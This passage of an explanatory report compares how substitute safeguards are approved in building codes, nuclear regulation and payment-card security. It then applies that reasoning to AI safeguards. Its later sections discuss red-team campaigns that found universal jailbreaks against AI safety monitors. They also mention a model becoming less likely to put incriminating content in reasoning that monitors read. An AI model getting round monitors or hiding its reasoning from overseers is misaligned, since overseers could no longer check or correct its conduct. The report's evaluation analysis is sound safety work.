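The code has continued to loosen. In the 12-storey category, the 2021 edition let builders expose timber ceilings equal to at most 20% of the floor area, and the 2024 edition lets them expose the whole ceiling. Softwood Lumber Board's *2027 I-Code Wins Keep Wood Products Competitive* reports that the American Wood Council, a trade body, defeated an attempt to reverse this for 2027. Further fire tests supported the change, so the industry's success does not show that the rule is unsafe. But once a substitute is in the code, an industry defends it, and opponents have to win a vote to remove it.

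### Who reviews a performance-based design?

The engineers of an unusual building may support their application with a computer model of how a fire would develop and how quickly people could leave. Few building departments employ anyone who can check such a model. The official can therefore require a peer review, which the 2022 proposal defined as an "independent and objective technical review conducted by an approved third party".

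The applicant may suggest a peer reviewer, but the official must approve the choice. The applicant usually pays for the review, although the 2024 code does not expressly require this. The code requires technical reports to be provided at no cost to the jurisdiction, but that rule does not mention peer review. After the review, the official makes the decision and may reject a design that the reviewer supports.

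This is better than letting the applicant choose its own judge, but it does not make the reviewer fully independent. In a small specialty, the reviewer may want work from the same developer later, a problem that also arises when AI companies pay for outside reviews. The official's veto helps only if the official knows enough to recognise an unsuitable reviewer. An official who cannot understand the model will probably adopt the reviewer's conclusion, regardless of who has the legal authority.

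The 2024 edition also has an exception that lets some performance-based designs follow the ICC's separate Performance Code, but it does not cover structural materials or structural designs. The exception is of little use where the law does not include the Performance Code. In the Washington State Building Code Council's *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment* (2024), an advisory group proposed deleting the matching exception from the state's fire code because Washington has not adopted the Performance Code.

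### Desktop assessments and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of Britain's workplace safety regulator, to review the building rules. A public inquiry investigated the fire and published its second and final report in September 2024.

English law sets a result for external walls, which must adequately resist the spread of fire. The housing ministry's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance on Assessments* (2018) explained that the official guidance gave two ways to achieve this. Each component could meet a standard for combustibility, or the complete wall could pass a large-scale fire test. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry stressed that a builder could follow the guidance and still breach the regulations.

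A desktop assessment, or "assessment in lieu of test", is a specialist's prediction of how an untested product or wall would perform, based on tests of similar ones. In its April 2018 consultation paper, MHCLG called these assessments an established part of the system. The practice is reasonable because many fire-test furnaces cannot hold anything larger than three metres by three, and testing every combination of panel, insulation and fixing would be very expensive.

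The method depends on relevant test data and a competent person to interpret it. Critics said some assessments of cladding relied on too little data, and in her interim report Hackitt also questioned the competence of some assessors. She recommended that the government significantly restrict desktop assessments. Her final report, as summarised in Designing Buildings' *Hackitt review of the building regulations and fire safety, final report*, did not call for a complete ban.

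Building's *Failures in refurbishment job that led to fire ‘likely widespread’ in construction*, a trade-press account of the Grenfell Inquiry's findings, reports that the Inquiry blamed the refurbishment team's incompetence for the combustible cladding. The Inquiry did not attribute the fire to a desktop assessment. The project's fire consultants had written that the work would have no adverse effect on external fire spread, subject to confirmation in a later report. They never produced that report, and nobody else on the project made sure they did.

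The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's findings on product certificates bear more directly on substitutes. Commercial bodies issued these certificates, and manufacturers used them to assure customers that their products met the relevant standards. The Inquiry found that by the time of the tower's refurbishment, the certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool". It examined certificates for the cladding panels and two insulation products, and found that manufacturers had manipulated tests and misled the market. It also criticised the British Board of Agrément, one of the certifiers, for failing to reconcile its need to attract customers with the rigour its work required. An American evaluation report can fail in the same way if the official does not check the evidence behind the agency's conclusion.

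When the government consulted on desktop assessments in 2018, 84% of those who answered the question agreed with restricting them, but 67% opposed banning them for all construction products. For walls that would otherwise need the large-scale test, 48% opposed a ban and 32% supported one. The respondents included manufacturers and trade associations, which had a commercial interest in the outcome.

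The government went further than Hackitt had recommended. From 21 December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes, student accommodation and boarding-school dormitories over 18 metres tall, so a desktop assessment could no longer justify using them there.

For other products, the revised guidance took effect on 21 January 2019. MHCLG's *Approved Document B December 2018 edition* (2018), a letter to building control bodies, warned that an assessment was not a way to avoid a necessary test. Assessments are for cases where testing is clearly impractical. If a product is too large for the furnace, for example, the manufacturer must first test a smaller version. An assessor now needs sufficient, relevant test evidence and must identify it so that others can check the reasoning. An organisation with the necessary expertise, such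 as an accredited laboratory, should carry out the assessment.

The government also asked for a stricter British standard for assessments of walls outside the ban. The British Standards Institution published it in 2019 as BS 9414. The Inquiry later advised caution in using even this standard and said it was no substitute for an assessment by a suitably qualified fire engineer.

The ban is cruder than the guidance because it also rules out structural timber panels in the external walls of tall blocks of flats, including designs that engineers might be able to show are safe. American code-writers were approving 18-storey timber buildings at almost the same time. But the ban is much easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out what the wall contains.

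England has also since stopped letting developers of high-rise residential buildings choose who checks their work. Developers could previously choose between the local authority and private inspectors, who competed for their business. Since October 2023, a national Building Safety Regulator has been the building control authority for these buildings.

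## When may a regulated firm approve its own departure from a rule?

The owner of an American nuclear plant can approve many changes itself and tell the regulator afterwards. Plants change their equipment and procedures all the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every change, so it has published tests that separate the changes an owner may approve from those the owner must submit. This can look laxer than England's approach to tall flats, where developers may no longer choose who checks their work. In the payment-card industry, a firm can design its own substitute for a security rule, but an outside assessor has to test it. AI developers approve many of their safeguards internally, so they too have to distinguish what they may approve themselves from what needs outside review.

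### Eight tests for a nuclear plant

Every American power reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it would. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner may change the plant or procedures described there without permission if the change passes eight tests and does not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If the change fails any of the tests, the owner needs a licence amendment before making it.

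Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. Their analogue controllers are wearing out, and the owner wants to replace them with digital ones that both run the same software.

| Would the change do any of the following? | The new pump controllers |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | No, because the pumps respond to accidents and do not cause them |
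| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | No, if the new controllers are as reliable as the old |
| Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse | No, because the pumps deliver the same water just as quickly |
| Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | No, because one pump is still enough if the other fails |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident | No |
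| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | Yes, because a software fault could stop both pumps at once |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | No |
| Depart from the report's method of evaluation | No, because the owner keeps the same calculations |

Assuming the report considers the loss of only one pump, the change fails the sixth test and the owner needs an amendment. This is true even if the new controllers would break down much less often, because a good result on one test cannot offset a failure on another. If it fitted a digital controller to one pump and an analogue one to the other, the pumps would no longer share a software fault, and the owner could probably proceed without an amendment.

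The tests mostly measure how far a change moves the plant away from what the NRC has already reviewed. A change can fail them and still be an improvement, in which case the NRC should approve it.

The eighth test, like the rocket-launch rule on risk analysis, is meant to keep the owner from relying on overly lenient calculations. The owner may adjust part of its existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for that use.

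The regulation does not define "minimal". Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed generally allows an owner to treat an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction as minimal if the likelihood less than doubles. For radiation doses, it allows an increase of up to 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit, subject to a separate ceiling. Each change becomes part of the baseline for the next. An owner that used the full 10% allowance ten times without hitting the ceiling would close about 65% of the original gap.

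The older version of the rule was worded more strictly. An owner needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question", which included any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident (Federal Register, 1999). Almost any change might increase some probability slightly, so the NRC replaced this with the "more than minimal" tests.

For each change it approves under the tests, the owner must write an evaluation explaining why the change did not need an amendment. It sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months. It must keep records of procedure changes for five years and records of plant changes until the licence ends, which can be decades later. NRC inspectors review a sample of the evaluations.

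That later check failed at San Onofre in California. The owner installed four new steam generators there in 2010 and 2011. It obtained amendments to the technical specifications but concluded that the design changes did not need approval. In January 2012 a tube in one generator leaked, and examinations found premature wear in thousands of others. The owner closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed weaknesses in the owner's evaluation. But an amendment review might also have missed the underlying problem, which was in the manufacturer's computer model of how steam would flow past the tubes.

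The NRC wants to let owners approve more themselves. On 1 July 2026 it proposed two changes to the rule, according to the trade magazine POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Owners could use numerical risk estimates, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase was no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they had an NRC-approved programme for checking their models. The first change would probably not help with the pump controllers, since they fail a test that has no "minimal" allowance. The second would weaken the safeguard against forgiving calculations. The NRC would rely more on reviewing the owner's checking process than on reviewing each model, and San Onofre is a reason to be cautious about that shift.

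Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gave 31 August as the comment deadline, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October, the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, but that rule dealt with another subject (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026). A September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its 27 rulemakings under that order.

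### Exemptions and the fire rules

An owner cannot use the eight tests to excuse itself from a regulation. For that it needs an exemption from the NRC. eCFR's *§ 50.12 Specific exemptions* requires that the exemption be lawful, present no "undue risk" to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. At least one of six special circumstances must also apply:

- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
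- Applying the rule would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cause undue hardship, or would cost far more than the NRC expected or than similar firms paid.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that compensates for any loss of safety.
- The relief is temporary and the owner has tried in good faith to comply.
- Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it wrote the rule, makes the exemption in the public interest.

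Only the fourth ground requires the owner to make up for lost safety. An exemption granted on another ground can leave a plant somewhat less safe than it would be under the rule, as long as the remaining risk is not "undue".

The fire-protection rules show what happens when a regulator has to grant exemptions in bulk. On 22 March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks around some cables with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam sealing them. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including some that served the emergency cooling systems.

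In 1980 the NRC issued prescriptive rules, known as Appendix R, for plants licensed before 1979, to ensure that a single fire could not destroy both sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor. Where both sets ran through the same area, an owner could generally comply by putting a three-hour fire barrier between them. The owner could instead separate them by 20 feet of space free of combustibles or enclose one set in a one-hour barrier, but both of these options also required fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers.

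Most of these plants already existed and had not been designed around a 20-foot rule. *Nuclear Safety*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that plants of different designs and ages had difficulty complying and sought exemptions. The NRC eventually issued about 900 exemptions from the technical requirements of Appendix R. The NRC explains that in a typical case, the plant could not separate two sets of equipment by 20 feet but could still keep one of them free of fire damage.

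A rule that fits badly will produce many sound requests for exemptions, so a large number of exemptions does not prove that the plants were unsafe. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington described the exemption process as a chance for owners to show that other systems protected the public "at the same high level". The NRC's staff were more candid, writing that an exemption could satisfy the purpose of a rule without keeping the fire risk as low as full compliance would, so granting exemptions might increase the risk somewhat (NRC, 1999).

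According to GAO's *Fire Protection* (2000), the NRC used risk assessments at 13 plants to see whether the exemptions it had granted since 1983 had together raised the fire risk, and generally found them not significant. That is reassuring but covers only a minority of plants. In 2008 GAO recommended a central database of exemptions and temporary measures, nationwide and for each reactor. NRC (2008) responded that every fire exemption had been evaluated, which did not fully answer GAO's point, because an agency can judge each request carefully and still not know how many exemptions one reactor depends on.

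Since 2004, owners have also been able to adopt NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard that relies on an analysis of the fire risks at the particular plant. The NRC expected it to reduce the need for exemptions, and the owners of Shearon Harris and Oconee volunteered to adopt it in 2005. The switch requires a licence amendment. Afterwards, the usual licence terms let the owner approve a change to its fire protection if the change adds less than 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the chance of core damage, or one accident in ten million years of operation. The limit is ten times stricter for accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early. The owner must also keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins.

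Under Appendix R, an owner has to ask the regulator about a cable that is 18 feet from its backup. Under NFPA 805, the owner may be able to settle the question with a calculation. The quality of the risk model then matters much more, because an error in it could affect every later decision.

Nieh has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". POWER reports that the July 2026 proposal would extend the NFPA 805 idea by letting owners propose alternatives to other fixed limits, such as those on temperature or pressure, without seeking an exemption. The NRC would still review the alternatives, but they would count as ways of complying with the rule rather than exemptions from it. The number of exemptions would therefore become a less reliable guide to how often plants depart from the prescribed measures.

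### Did anyone have to hear the public about Indian Point?

Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City, had relied since at least 1987 on a fire barrier called Hemyc, which was rated for one hour. In 2005 the NRC told plants that Hemyc shrank in tests and lasted less than an hour. The plant's owner, Entergy, reported in June 2006 that it was out of compliance and had begun hourly fire patrols. It then asked the NRC to accept a 30-minute barrier in two areas, and later lowered the requested time for one of them to 24 minutes.

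The NRC granted the exemption on 28 September 2007. It reasoned that the areas had flame-retardant cable coverings, detectors, suppression systems and few sources of ignition, so a shorter-lasting barrier would still achieve the rule's purpose. The state of New York objected the same day. State assemblyman Richard Brodsky and two campaign groups later submitted a statement from a mechanical engineer who called the 24-minute figure "entirely unrealistic". The engineer also objected to weighing the low chance of a fire against the severe consequences of one.

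The engineer and the NRC disagree about what the rule required. The barrier was the last of three layers of protection, after preventing fires and putting them out, and was meant for fires that got past the first two. The engineer thinks good detectors cannot replace it, while the NRC thinks they make it much less likely that a fire will test the barrier for a full hour.

The courts never decided that question for themselves. In 2009 the federal appeals court in New York dismissed a direct challenge because the law allowed such appeals over licence amendments but not exemptions. The opponents started again in a lower court and lost. On appeal, Judge Raggi (2013), in *Brodsky v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*, rejected all their arguments except one about public participation. Federal environmental rules required agencies to involve the public where practicable, but the NRC had considered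 the matter for 15 months without seeking comments or explaining why not. The agency pointed out that it had put Entergy's application online a month before the decision, but Raggi was not persuaded that this had given people a substantial opportunity to comment.

The ruling was narrow and did not require a hearing or any particular form of participation. It sent the case back for the NRC to explain itself or take other action. The NRC then invited comments, issued a new environmental assessment and left the exemption in place. A district judge upheld the result, according to Mid-Hudson News' *Judge upholds fire protection exemptions for Indian Point*. The comments did not change the outcome, but they forced the agency to reconsider its reasons in public. Raggi noted that NRC staff had recommended only eight of 26 earlier exemption requests at this plant, so the agency had not been lenient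 there.

The case exposed an odd difference in hearing rights. People affected can request a hearing when an owner fails one of the eight tests and needs a licence amendment, but they did not have the same right when an owner sought an exemption from a safety regulation. Brodsky won a chance to comment only through environmental law, and NRC (2026) has since proposed excluding more types of decision from environmental review.

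### Payment cards: the firm designs, the assessor tests

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to firms that store, process or transmit card data. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that writes it. The card companies and the banks that handle payments for shops, not the council, enforce the standard through contracts, and can fine a firm or stop it taking cards.

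The standard has long allowed compensating controls. A firm may use one if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the intent and rigour of the requirement, provide a similar level of defence and deal with any extra risk. It must also go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard, so a firm cannot offer something it already had to do. The control must work now and in future, so a firm that missed a security scan six months ago cannot use one today to make up for it.

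The council published an example with earlier editions in which a firm's administrators all shared one powerful account on its old servers. The standard requires individual accounts so that investigators can tell who did what. The firm could not remove the shared account, so it had administrators log in under their own names and borrow the extra powers for one command at a time, and the system logged each command. The firm records the constraint, the objective, the risk, the control and its tests on a worksheet, and the assessor re-evaluates the control every year.

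Version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022, added a "customized approach" for firms that could comply as written but prefer another method. Most requirements now come with a stated objective, and a firm can meet the objective instead. For example, the standard requires firms to review their firewall settings at least every six months. The objective is that periodic checks leave only authorised connections for which there is a current business need. A firm might use software that checks every connection daily and blocks any whose justification has expired. The process is as follows:

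1. The firm describes its control and explains how it meets the objective.
2. It writes a risk analysis covering the harm that the requirement is meant to prevent, and how its own control would change the likelihood and impact of that harm. The control must protect card data at least as well as the written requirement. Senior management approves the analysis, and the firm repeats it at least once a year.
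3. The firm tests the control, monitors it and keeps the evidence.
4. The assessor reviews all this, devises separate tests, carries them out and records the results.

The last step is hard because the standard does not set out the tests, as it does for an ordinary requirement. The assessor might have to add an unauthorised connection and see how soon the software blocks it, and would then have to decide whether a day was soon enough. An assessor who helped design the control may not assess it. The council intends the approach for firms with mature risk management, and a firm that only fills in a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use it.

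Firms cannot use the customized approach for some requirements. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. Firms also cannot substitute their own method for the scan of their internet-facing systems that a council-approved company must carry out every three months, because that would remove an outside check on them.

The firm chooses and pays the assessor. Assessors therefore have a reason to keep the client happy, but they also have some reason to be strict, because the council trains and qualifies them, reviews samples of their work and can strike them off. Some large firms use their own employees, trained by the council, as assessors, an arrangement that resembles the aircraft manufacturers' delegated units.

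Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, passed its yearly assessment in April 2008, a few months after intruders had broken into its corporate network. They later stole data from about 130 million cards, according to prosecutors. The case shows that a firm can pass an assessment and still be insecure, though a compensating control was not the central issue. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the theft became public, and a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in can usually find a requirement that the firm had broken.

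Outsiders see much less of this than of a nuclear plant's decisions. The assessor's report goes to the firm and to the banks or card companies that require it, and cardholders have no right to read it. Assessors must keep their evidence for at least three years. A nuclear owner's full evaluations usually stay at the plant too, but the NRC can demand them at any time, and the owner's summary reports are generally public. Nuclear plants also pay for their own oversight, through fees to the NRC, but they cannot hire a different inspector.

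## How can anyone show that a substitute safeguard is as safe as the required one?

A payment-card assessor reviewing an unfamiliar control and a building official reviewing an unfamiliar type of wall both have to decide what would count as proof. Some regulators set a higher burden of proof than others, and the FAA requires rocket companies to show equivalence "clearly and convincingly", but sound answers rely on much the same reasoning.

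Suppose a rule requires an AI developer to run a filter that misses at most 1% of dangerous requests. The developer would rather use a cheaper filter that misses 10% and add a monitor, a second AI model that reviews conversations and also misses 10%. To show that the pair is as safe as the required filter, the developer would have to do the following:

1. **State what the required measure is for.** The filter exists to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also starts its five-step process for evaluating safeguards by having developers state what the safeguards must achieve.
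2. **List the hazards it covers, including unstated ones.** The rule may not mention that the filter stops an answer before the user sees it. A monitor that raises an alarm an hour later has "caught" the request, but the user already has the answer.
3. **Fix the baseline.** This could be the 1% in the rule or the performance of the filter now in use. If that filter misses only 0.2%, a pair that misses 1% would satisfy the rule but let through five times as many dangerous requests.
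4. **Compare performance and uncertainty.** Both options should face the same requests, with the same definition of a miss, and the developer should say how far off each estimate could be.
5. **Check for new hazards and shared causes of failure.** The monitor may need stored conversations, which someone could steal, and its false alarms could swamp the staff who review them. The filter and the monitor may also miss the same requests.
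6. **Set conditions and keep checking.** The approval should specify the model and users it covers, how often the developer must retest, and which results would end it.

A developer that starts at the fourth step can choose tests that suit its substitute, because it has not yet committed to what the tests should measure.

### When two layers miss the same requests

If users make 10,000 dangerous requests and the cheaper filter misses 1,000, the result depends on how the monitor handles those 1,000.

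| Share of the filter's misses that the monitor also misses | Requests that get past both | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (failures are independent) | 100 | 1% |
| 40% | 400 | 4% |
| 100% (failures fully coincide) | 1,000 | 10% |

The pair matches the required filter only in the first row, but testing the filter and the monitor separately would give the same results in every row. In the second row, the monitor misses 400 of the filter's 1,000 misses and 600 of the other 9,000 requests, which is 10% of all 10,000. The developer therefore has to test the two together, or test the monitor on requests that the filter missed.

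*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. The paper compares seven techniques with seven general causes of failure and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these causes. The analysis is theoretical, so it does not provide failure rates.

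A layer that misses more requests overall can therefore be the better choice. If the filter misses 10% of requests, adding a monitor that misses 20%, independently of the filter, would lower the joint miss rate to 2%. The monitor that misses only 10% overall, but 40% of what the filter missed, would lower it only to 4%.

Two layers can fail together because the developer trained both on the same examples or because both struggle with an uncommon language, just as two reactor pumps can fail together if they run the same software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company keeps the model's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from the training of its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

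The card also includes figures for a rough check. OpenAI tested its monitor, which examines both the user's prompt and the model's answer, on difficult cases in two fields.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed when checking prompts | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Missed when checking answers | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Expected joint misses if the checks were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Missed overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |

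The third row is calculated from the first two, assuming that the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it. This seems likely because the overall result is better than either check's alone. On that assumption, the answer check missed about 42% of the biology cases that the prompt check had missed, close to the 40% in the example. In cybersecurity it missed about 77%, so checking the prompts as well added very little. Hard cases probably exaggerate the overlap, since a request that is hard to judge from the prompt may also be hard to judge from the answer. The same monitor also does both checks. Even so, multiplying the two miss rates would have made the combination look about four times better than it was.

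### How many tests are enough?

If a system misses 1% of requests, the chance that it gets through *n* random tests without a miss is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 tests. A developer that runs 299 random tests of the filter and monitor together and sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the pair misses at most 1% of requests.

The test is so strict that a pair that missed exactly 1% of requests would fail it 95% of the time, even though the pair complies with the rule. Even a pair that missed only 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The developer could plan a test that allows one miss, but that would take 473 requests. Using fewer requests would support a much weaker claim, even with no misses. Thirty requests without a miss, for example, show only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%.

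All of this assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the system will face. But people who attack a filter choose their requests, trying different wordings until one works, and they can then reuse it or pass it on. For someone who has such a wording, the miss rate may be close to 100%, whatever the average was in testing.

Even an unskilled attacker can get past a filter by trying repeatedly. Someone who makes 299 independent attempts against a filter that misses 1% has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Passing 300 random tests is therefore useful evidence of how a filter handles ordinary traffic, but weak evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. For that, it is better to measure how much time and effort it takes to defeat the safeguards.

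### How a safety case organises the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and proposes using safety cases to justify releasing models that people might misuse. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

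For the filter and monitor, the main claim would be that they let through no more dangerous help than the required filter. The developer would break this down into smaller claims that someone can check:

- The test requests resemble the ones that attackers would make. Independent experts on the relevant weapons or cyberattacks could review them.
- The pair misses at most 1% of these requests. The evidence would come from testing the two layers together.
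- Attackers need at least as long to defeat the pair as to defeat the required filter. Timed attempts on both would support this.
- The monitor acts before the user receives the answer. Engineers can measure the delay.
- The developer will repair or withdraw the system if its performance falls. It could show that it has staff for this and has practised.

A reviewer who rejects the main claim can then say which part of the argument fails. For example, if the developer had tested each layer separately, nothing would support the second claim.

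*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. A red team, a group the developer pays to attack its safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. A real attacker who is banned must also spend time getting another account. Banning red team members would slow the test down, so the developer lets them continue and adds to their totals the time they would have needed to get around the ban, which a separate team measures. An attack that escapes detection avoids this time penalty, so the results reflect how the bans depend on detection.

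The next stage uses time to estimate risk. Clymer and colleagues estimate yearly harm as *a* × *D* × *P*, where *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one and *P* is the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long people are willing to work. If an unguarded model would give someone a 20% chance of success after 100 hours, and the safeguards add 300 hours of work, then the same 20% chance now takes 400 hours. Few people may be willing to spend that long. The developer then subtracts the harm it would expect without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds.

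A developer could run this calculation once for the required safeguards and once for the substitute, which would put very different measures, such as a filter and a ban, on a common scale. The inputs are weak because experts have to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A comparison between two safeguards is somewhat more reliable than an estimate of total harm, because an error in *a* or *D* affects both sides equally.

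Their case also requires the red team to keep working after release and the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. The risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month is quick enough. But this result comes from illustrative numbers and depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

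Critics in older industries say that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. A long document with numbered claims can look rigorous even if the central claim depends on one expert's opinion. The format mostly helps a reader who is willing to look for that claim and knows enough to challenge it.

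### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and could restrict or ban accounts. Users who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

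The monitor has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether the content is dangerous. Both stages have to work for the monitor to catch dangerous content, unlike in the example, where either the filter or the monitor can catch a request. If each stage caught 90% of the dangerous material it received, together they would catch only 81%. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic.

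It tested the second stage on deliberately hard cases, including borderline requests and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The reasoning model flagged 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. The model would presumably do better on ordinary traffic, but serious attackers are more likely to produce hard cases. It also raised many false alarms, as only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged in the test belonged in the dangerous categories.

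OpenAI then had people attack the monitor, using slightly earlier models. UK AISI separately tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial |
| OpenAI's search for individual misses | 2,151 hours | 132 confirmed misses from 279 reports |
| UK AISI's test | About 10 hours | 1 universal jailbreak, with a 77.8% success rate when allowed 200 attempts |

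A "complete" jailbreak worked on all six of OpenAI's sample requests, and a "partial" one on at least four. OpenAI's testers needed an average of about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, and the company concluded that getting past the monitor took a lot of effort. UK AISI needed ten hours, which makes that conclusion hard to accept as a general claim. OpenAI also noticed that skilled teams found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled teams reported none. The average is therefore a poor guide to the attackers who matter most here, since OpenAI's own threat model concerns sustained, sophisticated campaigns.

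UK AISI's 77.8% success rate (the monitor's identical figure on prompts is a coincidence) shows why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had the same independent 0.75% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success 77.8% of the time. The real chance probably varied a lot between requests, so 0.75% is not an estimate of how often the monitor failed. But a system could satisfy a 1% limit on each attempt and still produce a result like UK AISI's.

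OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. It pointed out that the monitor was "only one part" of its safeguards, and it considered the remaining risk low enough for three reasons: finding a universal jailbreak would be difficult, users who succeeded could still face detection and enforcement, and OpenAI expected to find and fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly. Like the developer's argument in the example, OpenAI's relies on some layers to make up for gaps in another, though OpenAI did not claim equivalence to a prescribed safeguard. Whether the release complied with OpenAI's framework is a separate dispute.

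The layers can fail together. OpenAI's deeper review of a Codex account starts when the monitor flags a session, so an attack that the monitor misses may never lead to a review. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can also delay the detection of real attackers. Still, someone who needs 200 attempts, or days of experiments, will probably be flagged many times. Account enforcement is therefore a plausible defense against people who develop their own jailbreaks, but a weaker one against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else.

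OpenAI published no figure for how often all the layers fail together. Its internal safety group relied on a longer report, parts of which the company withheld because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders have detailed evidence of gaps in one layer and only a description of how the other layers would cover those gaps.

### Newer tests

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak from that search and blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks. The safeguards cut this to 10.0% at first, and to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

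The zero applies to that one attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had given its testers information that real attackers would lack, such as the exact wording of its policies and the monitor's reasoning, so an outsider would find this harder than the speed suggests.

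Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the main GPT-5.6 model. This test excluded the monitor and other safeguards outside the model. Four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards too and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and the company took measures against them.

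In another test of Astra, attackers could adapt to the model's replies, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt in a series. This scoring reflects what a safeguard has to do in practice better than an average over separate requests does.

UK AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Such an increase is useful evidence for a substitute safeguard because it measures the obstacle an attacker faces. But this evidence can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak method, so an approval based on it would need frequent retesting.

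A new model can also undermine an approval. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning it writes before answering, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs that the model is acting against instructions. An approval based on how well such a monitor worked with the older model should not carry over to Astra without new tests.

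### What if nobody measured the original safeguard?

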